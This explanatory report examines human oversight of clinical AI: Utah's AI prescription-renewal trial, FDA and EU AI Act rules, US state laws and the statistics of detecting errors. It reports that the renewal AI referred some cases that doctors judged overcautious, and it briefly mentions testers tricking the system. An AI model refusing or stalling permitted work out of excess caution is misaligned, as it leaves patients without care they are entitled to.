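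Even a good score needs local maintenance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography AI on live cases, the scores had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold. Software updates can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version of one program gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Lång and colleagues plan to keep MASAI's scans so that they can run new software on them, which will show how the scores change but not how radiologists respond to them.

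Screening mistakes are also unusually easy to discover. A missed cancer that grows is usually diagnosed later, and researchers can use a cancer registry to trace it back to the scan. There is no such registry for allergies that a scribe left out of a note, so a hospital that cut review of low-risk notes might never learn what it had missed.

Finally, the possible harm from an error varies much less between scans than between other AI outputs. Missing a cancer is serious on any scan, so a programme can reasonably allocate its readers by the likelihood of cancer alone. By contrast, ranking a clinic's AI-drafted messages by likelihood of error would put a probable typing mistake above an improbable fatal dose.

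## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

In Skåne, a risk score determined which scans no longer got a second reader. Utah plans to remove doctors from AI-prepared prescription renewals based on a cruder measure, the number of patients. The software belongs to Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its renewal service opened to Utah residents in January 2026. Normally, only licensed professionals can legally prescribe, so the state waived some of its rules under a programme for testing AI.

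The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms of the trial. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor. The lookup provides a second source that can reveal when the photographed prescription is out of date.

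Next, the chatbot interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. If the answers fit the guidelines, the software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. A case goes to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient or pharmacist asks for a doctor.

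Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, but the doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert. Doctronic relies on patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), though it also sends the renewal to Surescripts. The prescribing doctor, who is the person most likely to know that the patient should have stopped the drug, may therefore learn of the renewal late or never.

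The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The signed list has 192 drugs, from vitamin E and melatonin to treatments for heart failure. It omits insulin, methotrexate and the older blood thinner warfarin, but includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are high-alert because an error can cause a major bleed or a stroke. It also includes glipizide and glimepiride, two of the sulfonylureas that ISMP lists as high-alert.

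The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the memo, which identifies kidney function as a relevant test result for metformin, a drug on the list, and proposes compulsory blood tests for several other listed drugs.

### What the three phases require

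Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out how doctors' review shrinks.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors and a yearly review of the system |

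Some press reports, including one in Medical Economics (2026), said that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement's review provision counts the first 250 patients in total and doesn't mention drug classes. The drug list has nine classes, so a count by class would have meant 2,250 reviews before renewals were issued, including 250 for the class that contains blood thinners. With a single count, the 250 patients could include very few people who take blood thinners.

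Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

Reviewing a renewal afterwards can still protect the patient if the harm develops slowly enough. For example, a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can phone a patient who has just collected 90 days of tablets. However, the agreement sets no deadline for the phase-two reviews.

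It lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the results needed to begin the next phase. The phase-three measures include patient satisfaction but not bleeds or hospital admissions, although Doctronic must report any harm it learns of.

Under the agreement, a renewal can also carry the name of a doctor who has never read it. The state promised not to discipline doctors who rely on the AI while serving as the named prescriber, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, the doctor's name would be even weaker evidence of checking than a sign-off, because it wouldn't record any act of approval.

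### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals. They considered the remaining referrals overcautious. Out of 100 requests, that works out as follows:

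| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Overcautious | 9 |

The six are the important ones for safety. In each, the reviewing doctor wanted something that was missing, such as a laboratory result, so these may have been errors of omission.

Fierce Healthcare reports a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts the cases in which at least one of two doctors found renewal appropriate. The second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had wanted more information. If the 97% refers to the recommended renewals, about two of the 72 had neither doctor's approval. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody re-examined the first doctor's approvals. Second doctors apparently overturned about two-thirds of the objections, so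 the reviewers often disagreed, and a second doctor would probably have objected to some of the approvals too.

All of these doctors worked for Doctronic, so they had more reason than an outsider to give its product the benefit of the doubt. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the chatbot never asked about them, the doctor would see nothing wrong in the interview. Their review was a primed check from a shared source. An independent check would have to start from the patient or the hospital record.

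Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If Doctronic kept to the agreement, the results cover at most 250 patients, some of whom asked for several renewals. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's programme page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. These findings are reassuring about the service as it then ran, with a doctor approving every renewal. They are much weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a dangerous renewal that a doctor stopped would never have become an incident. According to the same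 page, outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### What 250 patients can show

If Doctronic made a severe error in one of every 1,000 cases, it would still have a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of handling 250 cases without one. Finishing phase one with no severe errors therefore would not rule out an error rate that high.

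The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of severe errors. If the true rate were 1.2%, 250 cases would contain no severe error only about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally treat 1.2% as the highest rate still compatible with finding no severe errors in 250 cases. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

| Cases without a severe error | Highest plausible rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 error |
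|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a year, a severe error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 severe errors a year, and a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100. Completing the first two phases would rule out the higher rate but not the lower one.

The table's figures also depend on reviewers recognising every severe error they see. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a third of the faulty ones. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, finding no severe errors in 250 cases would be compatible with a true severe-error rate of about 3.6%.

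Phase one provides much weaker evidence about individual drugs. If 2% of patients asked for apixaban or rivaroxaban, phase one would include five of them. Five correct renewals would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. The other 245 patients would add little evidence about these two drugs, since software that renews melatonin correctly may still fail to ask about bleeding.

Most requests are probably safe to renew, which is another reason why the count is a weak test. If one request in 50 were dangerous and the AI wrongly approved a fifth of those, phase one would contain about five dangerous requests, and the AI would have about a one-in-three chance of handling all five correctly. If testers instead submitted 50 invented requests that the AI should refuse, they would almost certainly catch it approving at least one. Planted errors have revealed weaknesses in the work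 of nurses and radiotherapy physicists that ordinary records did not, and they would cost little here because testers could use fictional patients entered on a screen.

Phase three audits only a sample of renewals, and most errors would reach the patient before anyone checked the renewal. With 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% audit covers 500. An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten errors a month, and in 61% of months the sample would include none of them. With only 100 renewals a month, the audit would cover five. Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation, which could extend the coverage, but the agreement doesn't require that model to come from a different developer or to pass a test of its own.

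A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals its doctors considered overcautious. That would help patients who are waiting for tablets they need. But the doctors endorsed 19 referrals for every nine they considered overcautious, so if the tuning can't distinguish between the two, most of the extra approvals would be for renewals that the doctors agreed should be referred. Part 3C doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after such a change.

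### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It mainly argues that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone should consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

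Doctors' associations took a similar view. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians objected to any plan for an AI to approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, as in phases two and three of the trial. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also disputed that renewals are low-risk enough to automate.

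The state answered the board the next day and refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the service already met the standard of care because a licensed physician approved every renewal. The state also gets monthly reports and can cancel the trial at any time. This is a strong defence of phase one, but it does not answer the board's objection to the later phases, which are meant to remove the physician approval that the defence depends on.

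The two sides also disagreed about who had vetted the plan. The state said that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that their suggestions had changed it. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and that none was a doctor. A later presentation to the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists an advisory group that includes practising clinicians. The group also includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, who had written a commentary on the trial, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget quotes Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

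### How renewals ordinarily happen

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes how clinicians covering for colleagues work through a queue of requests with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill on their own authority, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, using only the pharmacy's records. It would be odd to require the AI to have a complete medical record when these clinicians and pharmacists often work without one.

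The memo also sets out the weaknesses of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, but neither is possible in a text conversation. Missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. A dispensing record shows that the patient collected the tablets, but not whether their kidneys have since deteriorated.

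The comparison is also about how much information each kind of prescriber has, but it would be more useful to compare how many errors each makes. According to the memo itself, national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. In a fairer test, the AI and doctors working through their usual queue would receive the same requests. Outside reviewers would then judge both sets of decisions without knowing which was which, and might well find that the AI made fewer errors.

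Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. A patient who runs out of apixaban loses protection against stroke. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, but only some of those patients stopped because they couldn't get a renewal. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. According to the programme page in the spring, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

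The state chose a compromise on medical records. Doctronic would have to recommend, by a patient's second visit, that the patient either share their records or book a free video appointment. Patients could decline both, and the company would record why. The state rejected a strict requirement because it would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These people may benefit most from the service, but they have no one else watching for side effects.

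### Blood thinners and other drugs on the list

Criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards did change the rules for individual drugs. The same memo proposed:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each renewal, and pass any "yes" to a doctor; 30 days' supply at first, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and then twice a year, with current blood results on file |
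| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

Unlike the phases, these rules sort renewals by the harm an error could do. The rule for blood thinners is especially good because it includes a current laboratory result, which the patient and the chatbot can't supply. However, the proposed rule omits ticagrelor, even though it prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel and the list puts both drugs in the same class.

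The State of Utah presentation says the state has removed one drug, presumably flecainide, and clarified the process for certain others. Before launch, outside experts had persuaded the state to drop several drugs they considered too risky.

The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. Doctronic would do most of the checking for errors under phase three, and expecting to pay for severe ones would give it a reason to look for them.

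### The programme by December 2026

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but about seven months after the launch the trial was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, so the service needs the extension to continue in December. The state has started an independent review, which includes outside validation of the data Doctronic reported, and has set up a joint working group with the licensing board. The review could show how often the company's doctors were right to agree with its AI, but only if the reviewers can consult information beyond the AI's interviews.

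Utah has also approved other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs other than benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other triggers. As with Doctronic, review starts with the first 250 requests, even though Legion's patients and drugs are quite different.

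Nolla Health's system goes further than renewals by issuing first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it treats adults whose acne isn't severe, using facial photographs and a fixed set of approved creams and other topical products. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. In the same article, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system also needs federal clearance as a medical device, which a state can't waive.

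August AI is approved to renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness is approved to design pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had begun by 8 October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that all three new trials could eventually run without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The State of Utah presentation mentions about 40 further proposals.

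If Nolla made no severe errors with its first 100 patients, its severe error rate could still be about 3%. That is a weaker test than Doctronic's, but an unsuitable acne cream will usually do less harm than an unsuitable blood thinner. Doctronic's list includes both low-risk and high-risk drugs, and a patient renewing vitamin E counts as much toward completing phase one as a patient renewing the blood thinner apixaban.

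## Laws that require a human to review AI output

The rules below keep a person involved, but none of them requires an independent check. Some require software developers to make review possible, while others require a clinician to do the reviewing. Utah, by contrast, waived its rules so that an AI could eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor had read them.

### The FDA's condition for decision-support software

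The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that recommends a treatment can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
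3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition concerns what the software shows and doesn't require clinicians to review anything. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, lists what the FDA recommends developers provide. The list includes the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, a plain account of how the developers built and tested it, and the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing.

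Two of the FDA's examples show how the condition works. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs meets it because the doctor can read the full studies behind the list and see which ones best match the patient. A ranked list of depression treatments fails because the software provides neither the full studies nor a way to see which ones best match the patient, so it counts as a device. Severity doesn't explain the difference, since a wrong cancer drug could easily do more harm than a wrong antidepressant.

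A sepsis alarm can't qualify for the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alarm. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

"Independently" means less here than in a double check, because the doctor reads the recommendation before looking into the reasons for it. This is a primed check, though with good sources to hand. It could catch a drug that the studies don't support, but is much less likely to reveal one that is missing from the list. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases, and it doesn't specify what share of wrong recommendations clinicians should be able to catch.

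The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. It issued the first revision on 6 January without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic for the doctor to consider, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees one suggestion instead of a list has to think of any alternatives unaided.

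The same revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions stays the same, and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical". The current version, dated 29 January, only deleted some leftover wording.

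### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, these systems include most AI medical devices, because the high-risk class covers any AI device that an outside body must assess under EU device law.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

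Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It doesn't require anyone to review every output, so a hospital could check every dose an AI proposes but only a sample of less dangerous outputs. The article doesn't specify how much oversight a particular risk requires.

The EU AI Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason: a wrong match can have significant consequences. ISMP uses the same reasoning when it puts a drug on its high-alert list.

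However, both people start from the system's match, and one of them may be the system's operator. If the photograph is blurred, they can make the same mistake, just as two nurses can misread the same label. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or deportation, so the exception covers some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

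Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the date to 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk biometric systems, which is when the two-person rule will start. The rules for devices could change again before 2028, because the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

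### Records in Texas, messages in California and scribes in England

Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, if they review all records created with AI. They must also tell patients about their use of AI.

The duty became vaguer as the bill moved through the Texas Legislature. The introduced version covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to ensure that the information was accurate before they entered it in the record. A House amendment replaced the review clause, and the final law requires only a review "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board". A legislative analysis describes the aim as making sure that the data is accurate, but the section itself no longer mentions accuracy or requires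 the review to happen before the information is entered.

The final law drops "or other purposes", so an AI scribe that only writes up the visit may fall outside it. Yet a scribe that recommends nothing can still reverse a finding, for example by leaving the "null" out of "null demyelination". Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes* lists no amendment to the section since 2025.

California's AB 3030 applies to clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. The Medical Board of California supported the bill, and a 2024 bill summary for the board lists this exemption among the recent amendments. The law does not cover messages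 about appointments and billing, as JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* explains.

The exemption sets no minimum for the review, such as opening the patient's chart. A physician who read the draft that described ketoacidosis as a stomach bug and sent it unchanged would apparently qualify. The child's parent would then receive dangerous advice without the disclaimer that AI had written it. The disclaimer might have prompted the parent to phone and check.

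NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes covers the kind of output that the Texas law may miss. Under the guidance, clinicians should review the scribe's text, and correct it where necessary, before anyone acts on it, whether it is a note about a cold or a letter about suspected cancer. The guidance also states that software that summarises a conversation, rather than only transcribing it, is likely to be a medical device.

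### Which rules depend on harm severity

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has to act | Effect of harm severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Software that might qualify for the exemption | The developer, by showing the basis for recommendations | None, though urgent uses can't qualify |
| EU Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | The manufacturer and the hospital | Oversight must match the risk, with no levels set |
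| EU two-person rule | A remote biometric match | Two people who verify the match | The reason for the rule, which covers every match alike |
| Texas SB 1188 | AI used for diagnostic purposes | The practitioner | None |
| California AB 3030 | An AI-written message on a clinical matter | The clinic, unless a provider reviews the message | None |
| NHS England guidance | Text from an AI scribe | The clinician | None on whether to review |

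Another Texas law, SB 815, applies to companies that decide whether care is medically necessary. They may not use an AI algorithm as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Legislature Passes New Laws Impacting Health Care Industry* (2025). The ban doesn't cover approvals. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, because a wrong refusal can deprive someone of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly wastes money. But the law treats refusing chemotherapy the same as refusing a slightly better knee brace.

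The FDA may eventually give more weight to the severity of potential harm. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which places each use of AI on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and the other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output.

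Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports some of the FDA's examples of risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising on long-acting insulin adjustments is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor." Software for patients may also count as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to check it.

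This grid is closer to a high-alert drug list than anything in the current guidance is, but it doesn't yet specify what a hospital or developer should do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring. The FDA's discussion paper changes no policy, and formal guidance could be years away. The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

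### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on algorithms that governments use, for example to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Green argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the difference. The promise of a human reviewer also makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and harder to hold its vendor responsible.

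The first part of this argument is too broad for medicine. Physicians caught only a third of the faulty AI-drafted messages, but radiotherapy physicists caught 92% of the mismatches between a planned and a prescribed dose. Clinicians can do some kinds of oversight well, especially when they have something definite to compare. But most of the rules above don't distinguish between tasks people can check and those they can't.

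The second part applies well to the American rules. Under the FDA's guidance, software can avoid the agency's scrutiny partly because a doctor is able to review its advice. In California, a provider's review replaces the warning to the patient. In both cases, review takes the place of another safeguard, so patients can end up worse off if the review doesn't work.

Suppose software gives harmful advice in 6% of cases and doctors catch a third of it, so patients still get harmful advice in 4%. If testing before sale would have led the developer to cut the rate to 2%, patients would have been safer with tested software and no reviewer. Having both would be best, but a rule that accepts either gives developers and clinics a reason to choose the cheaper one.

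Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms run alone.

### Proving that reviewers catch errors

This kind of evidence is hard to specify in a law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. But a hospital could pass every item while its reviewers missed most errors. The auditor could instead watch people oversee the system for a set period and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correct.

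Langer and colleagues favour some combination of the two, because experiments are expensive, need expert staff, and may not carry over from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues wrote while standards bodies were still working on the details. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

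For short outputs, however, testing need not take long. Suppose a clinic plants 50 errors among 1,000 AI-drafted messages in a test inbox. At 30 seconds a message, its physicians would need a little over eight hours in total. If they caught 45 of the 50 errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. Physicians who know about a test will probably read more carefully than usual, and one error in 20 messages is probably more than they would see in practice, so the test would overstate their usual catch rate. It would still reveal a catch rate as low as one in three. Testing the review of radiotherapy plans would take far longer, because each plan takes far longer to review.

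### Elish's account of blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose behaviour they didn't understand. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

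The health service similarly described the false diabetes diagnosis in London as a one-off human error. That description was accurate about the last step but omitted the software that had made that step dangerous.

A duty to review can determine who is liable for an error without making the error less likely. Texas requires the practitioner to review all AI-made records, however many there are and however little time the employer allows. If a record turns out to be wrong, a practitioner who skimmed it has broken the rule, and one who read it carefully but missed the error may struggle to prove they read it carefully. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that in Europe, how closely a person followed the oversight instructions will matter if the system causes harm.

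The European rules spread responsibility more widely. The manufacturer must build a system that people can oversee, and the hospital must assign trained staff to oversee it and give them authority and support. A doctor with 200 AI notes to sign in an hour could argue that the hospital had failed in its duty. NHS England similarly warns organisations in its guidance that they may be liable for claims arising from AI scribes.

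Utah, by contrast, promised not to discipline doctors whose names appear on prescription renewals they haven't read. This protects doctors from being blamed for the AI's mistakes, but it also removes a reason for them to read the renewals.

### Reasons to keep a reviewer

One reply to Green and Elish is that human review makes someone accountable. A patient with a wrong diagnosis needs someone who can explain it, correct it and answer a complaint. A clinician whose licence is at stake also has a strong reason to read the output before signing. This reply works only if the clinician has the time and information to catch the error, and the authority to reject the output. Otherwise the threat of punishment worries clinicians without making patients much safer. A fair rule would hold the clinician responsible for errors that a careful reader could have caught in the time available, and the hospital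 or vendor for the rest.

Another argument for human review is that patients trust care more when they know a person is involved. That may be a good reason to have a doctor discuss an AI's advice with the patient, even if the doctor rarely changes it. But the trust is justified only if the doctor does what the patient thinks they do. A patient in California who gets a message without an AI disclaimer may reasonably assume that a clinician considered their case, when the clinician may have spent ten seconds on the draft.

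The strongest reply is that reviewers who miss many individual errors can still notice when a system is failing badly, and stop it. Suppose a faulty update puts a serious error in one note in five, and a doctor notices only a third of such errors. The doctor would still have a 75% chance of noticing at least one within 20 notes. If only one note in 1,000 contained a serious error, the chance would be less than 1%. Ordinary review therefore protects much better against a sudden breakdown than against a rare mistake.

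Article 14 includes the power to stop a system, but the person who notices an error may not recognise it as part of a wider failure. A doctor who finds one strange note will probably correct it and move on. If 30 doctors each do this on the same morning, only someone who sees all 30 corrections can tell that the software has failed. Hospitals would need to collect corrections as they happen and give a particular person the authority to switch the system off.

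## Sorting AI outputs by the harm an error would do

None of these laws specifies which outputs clinicians should spend most of their time checking. To decide, a hospital needs to know how bad the worst plausible error is, whether anyone can undo it, who else might catch it, how well the check works, and how much time and money the check takes.

| Case | Worst plausible error | Can staff undo it? | Later chance to catch it | Is the check independent? | Measured catch rate | Cost |
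|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-alert drug order with a hard stop | Death | Sometimes, within days | Pharmacist and nurse; few chances at home | Yes, if the data in the order are right | Not measured | Seconds, plus any correct orders it blocks |
| Drug checked by two nurses | Death | Often not, once injected | The patient's reaction | On 1% of doses in Sydney | 78%, or 66% with one nurse (simulation) | 6.4 minutes of a second nurse's time |
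| AI-proposed dose | Death | Sometimes, with an antidote | Pharmacist, nurse and pump limits | Yes, if software recalculates from the record | 52% of dosing errors, by pharmacists alone (invented cases) | Seconds for software, minutes for a pharmacist |
| AI-drafted message | Death | Only if the patient gets help in time | Almost none | No | One in three (simulation) | Perhaps 30 seconds |
| AI visit note | Death, for example from a missing allergy | Yes, until someone acts on it | Later clinicians and the patient | Partly, through memory of the visit | Not measured | Reading and editing time |
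| AI treatment advice | Death | Depends on the delay | The next visit | Only if the doctor makes a plan first | Not measured for omissions | The time to make that plan |
| AI-scored mammogram | A missed cancer | Partly | Symptoms or the next screening | No, the reader sees the score first | 80.5% of cancers, or 73.8% with two readers and no AI | 44% fewer readings |
| AI prescription renewal in Utah | A major bleed or stroke | Often not | Pharmacist; the usual doctor gets no alert | No, the reviewer relies on the AI's interview | Not measured | A doctor's review of every case until phase three |

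Nearly every kind of output could contribute to a death, so a hospital can't sort them by type alone. Outputs differ much more in how likely someone is to catch an error later. A pharmacist and a nurse can still catch a wrong dose, while a wrong message goes straight to the patient. Software recalculation is the cheapest check in the table and one of the most independent. The catch rates come from very different tasks, so hospitals can't use them to rank the professions.

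### Multiplying three scores

Many hospitals rank hazards with failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores and works on the failures with the highest results first.

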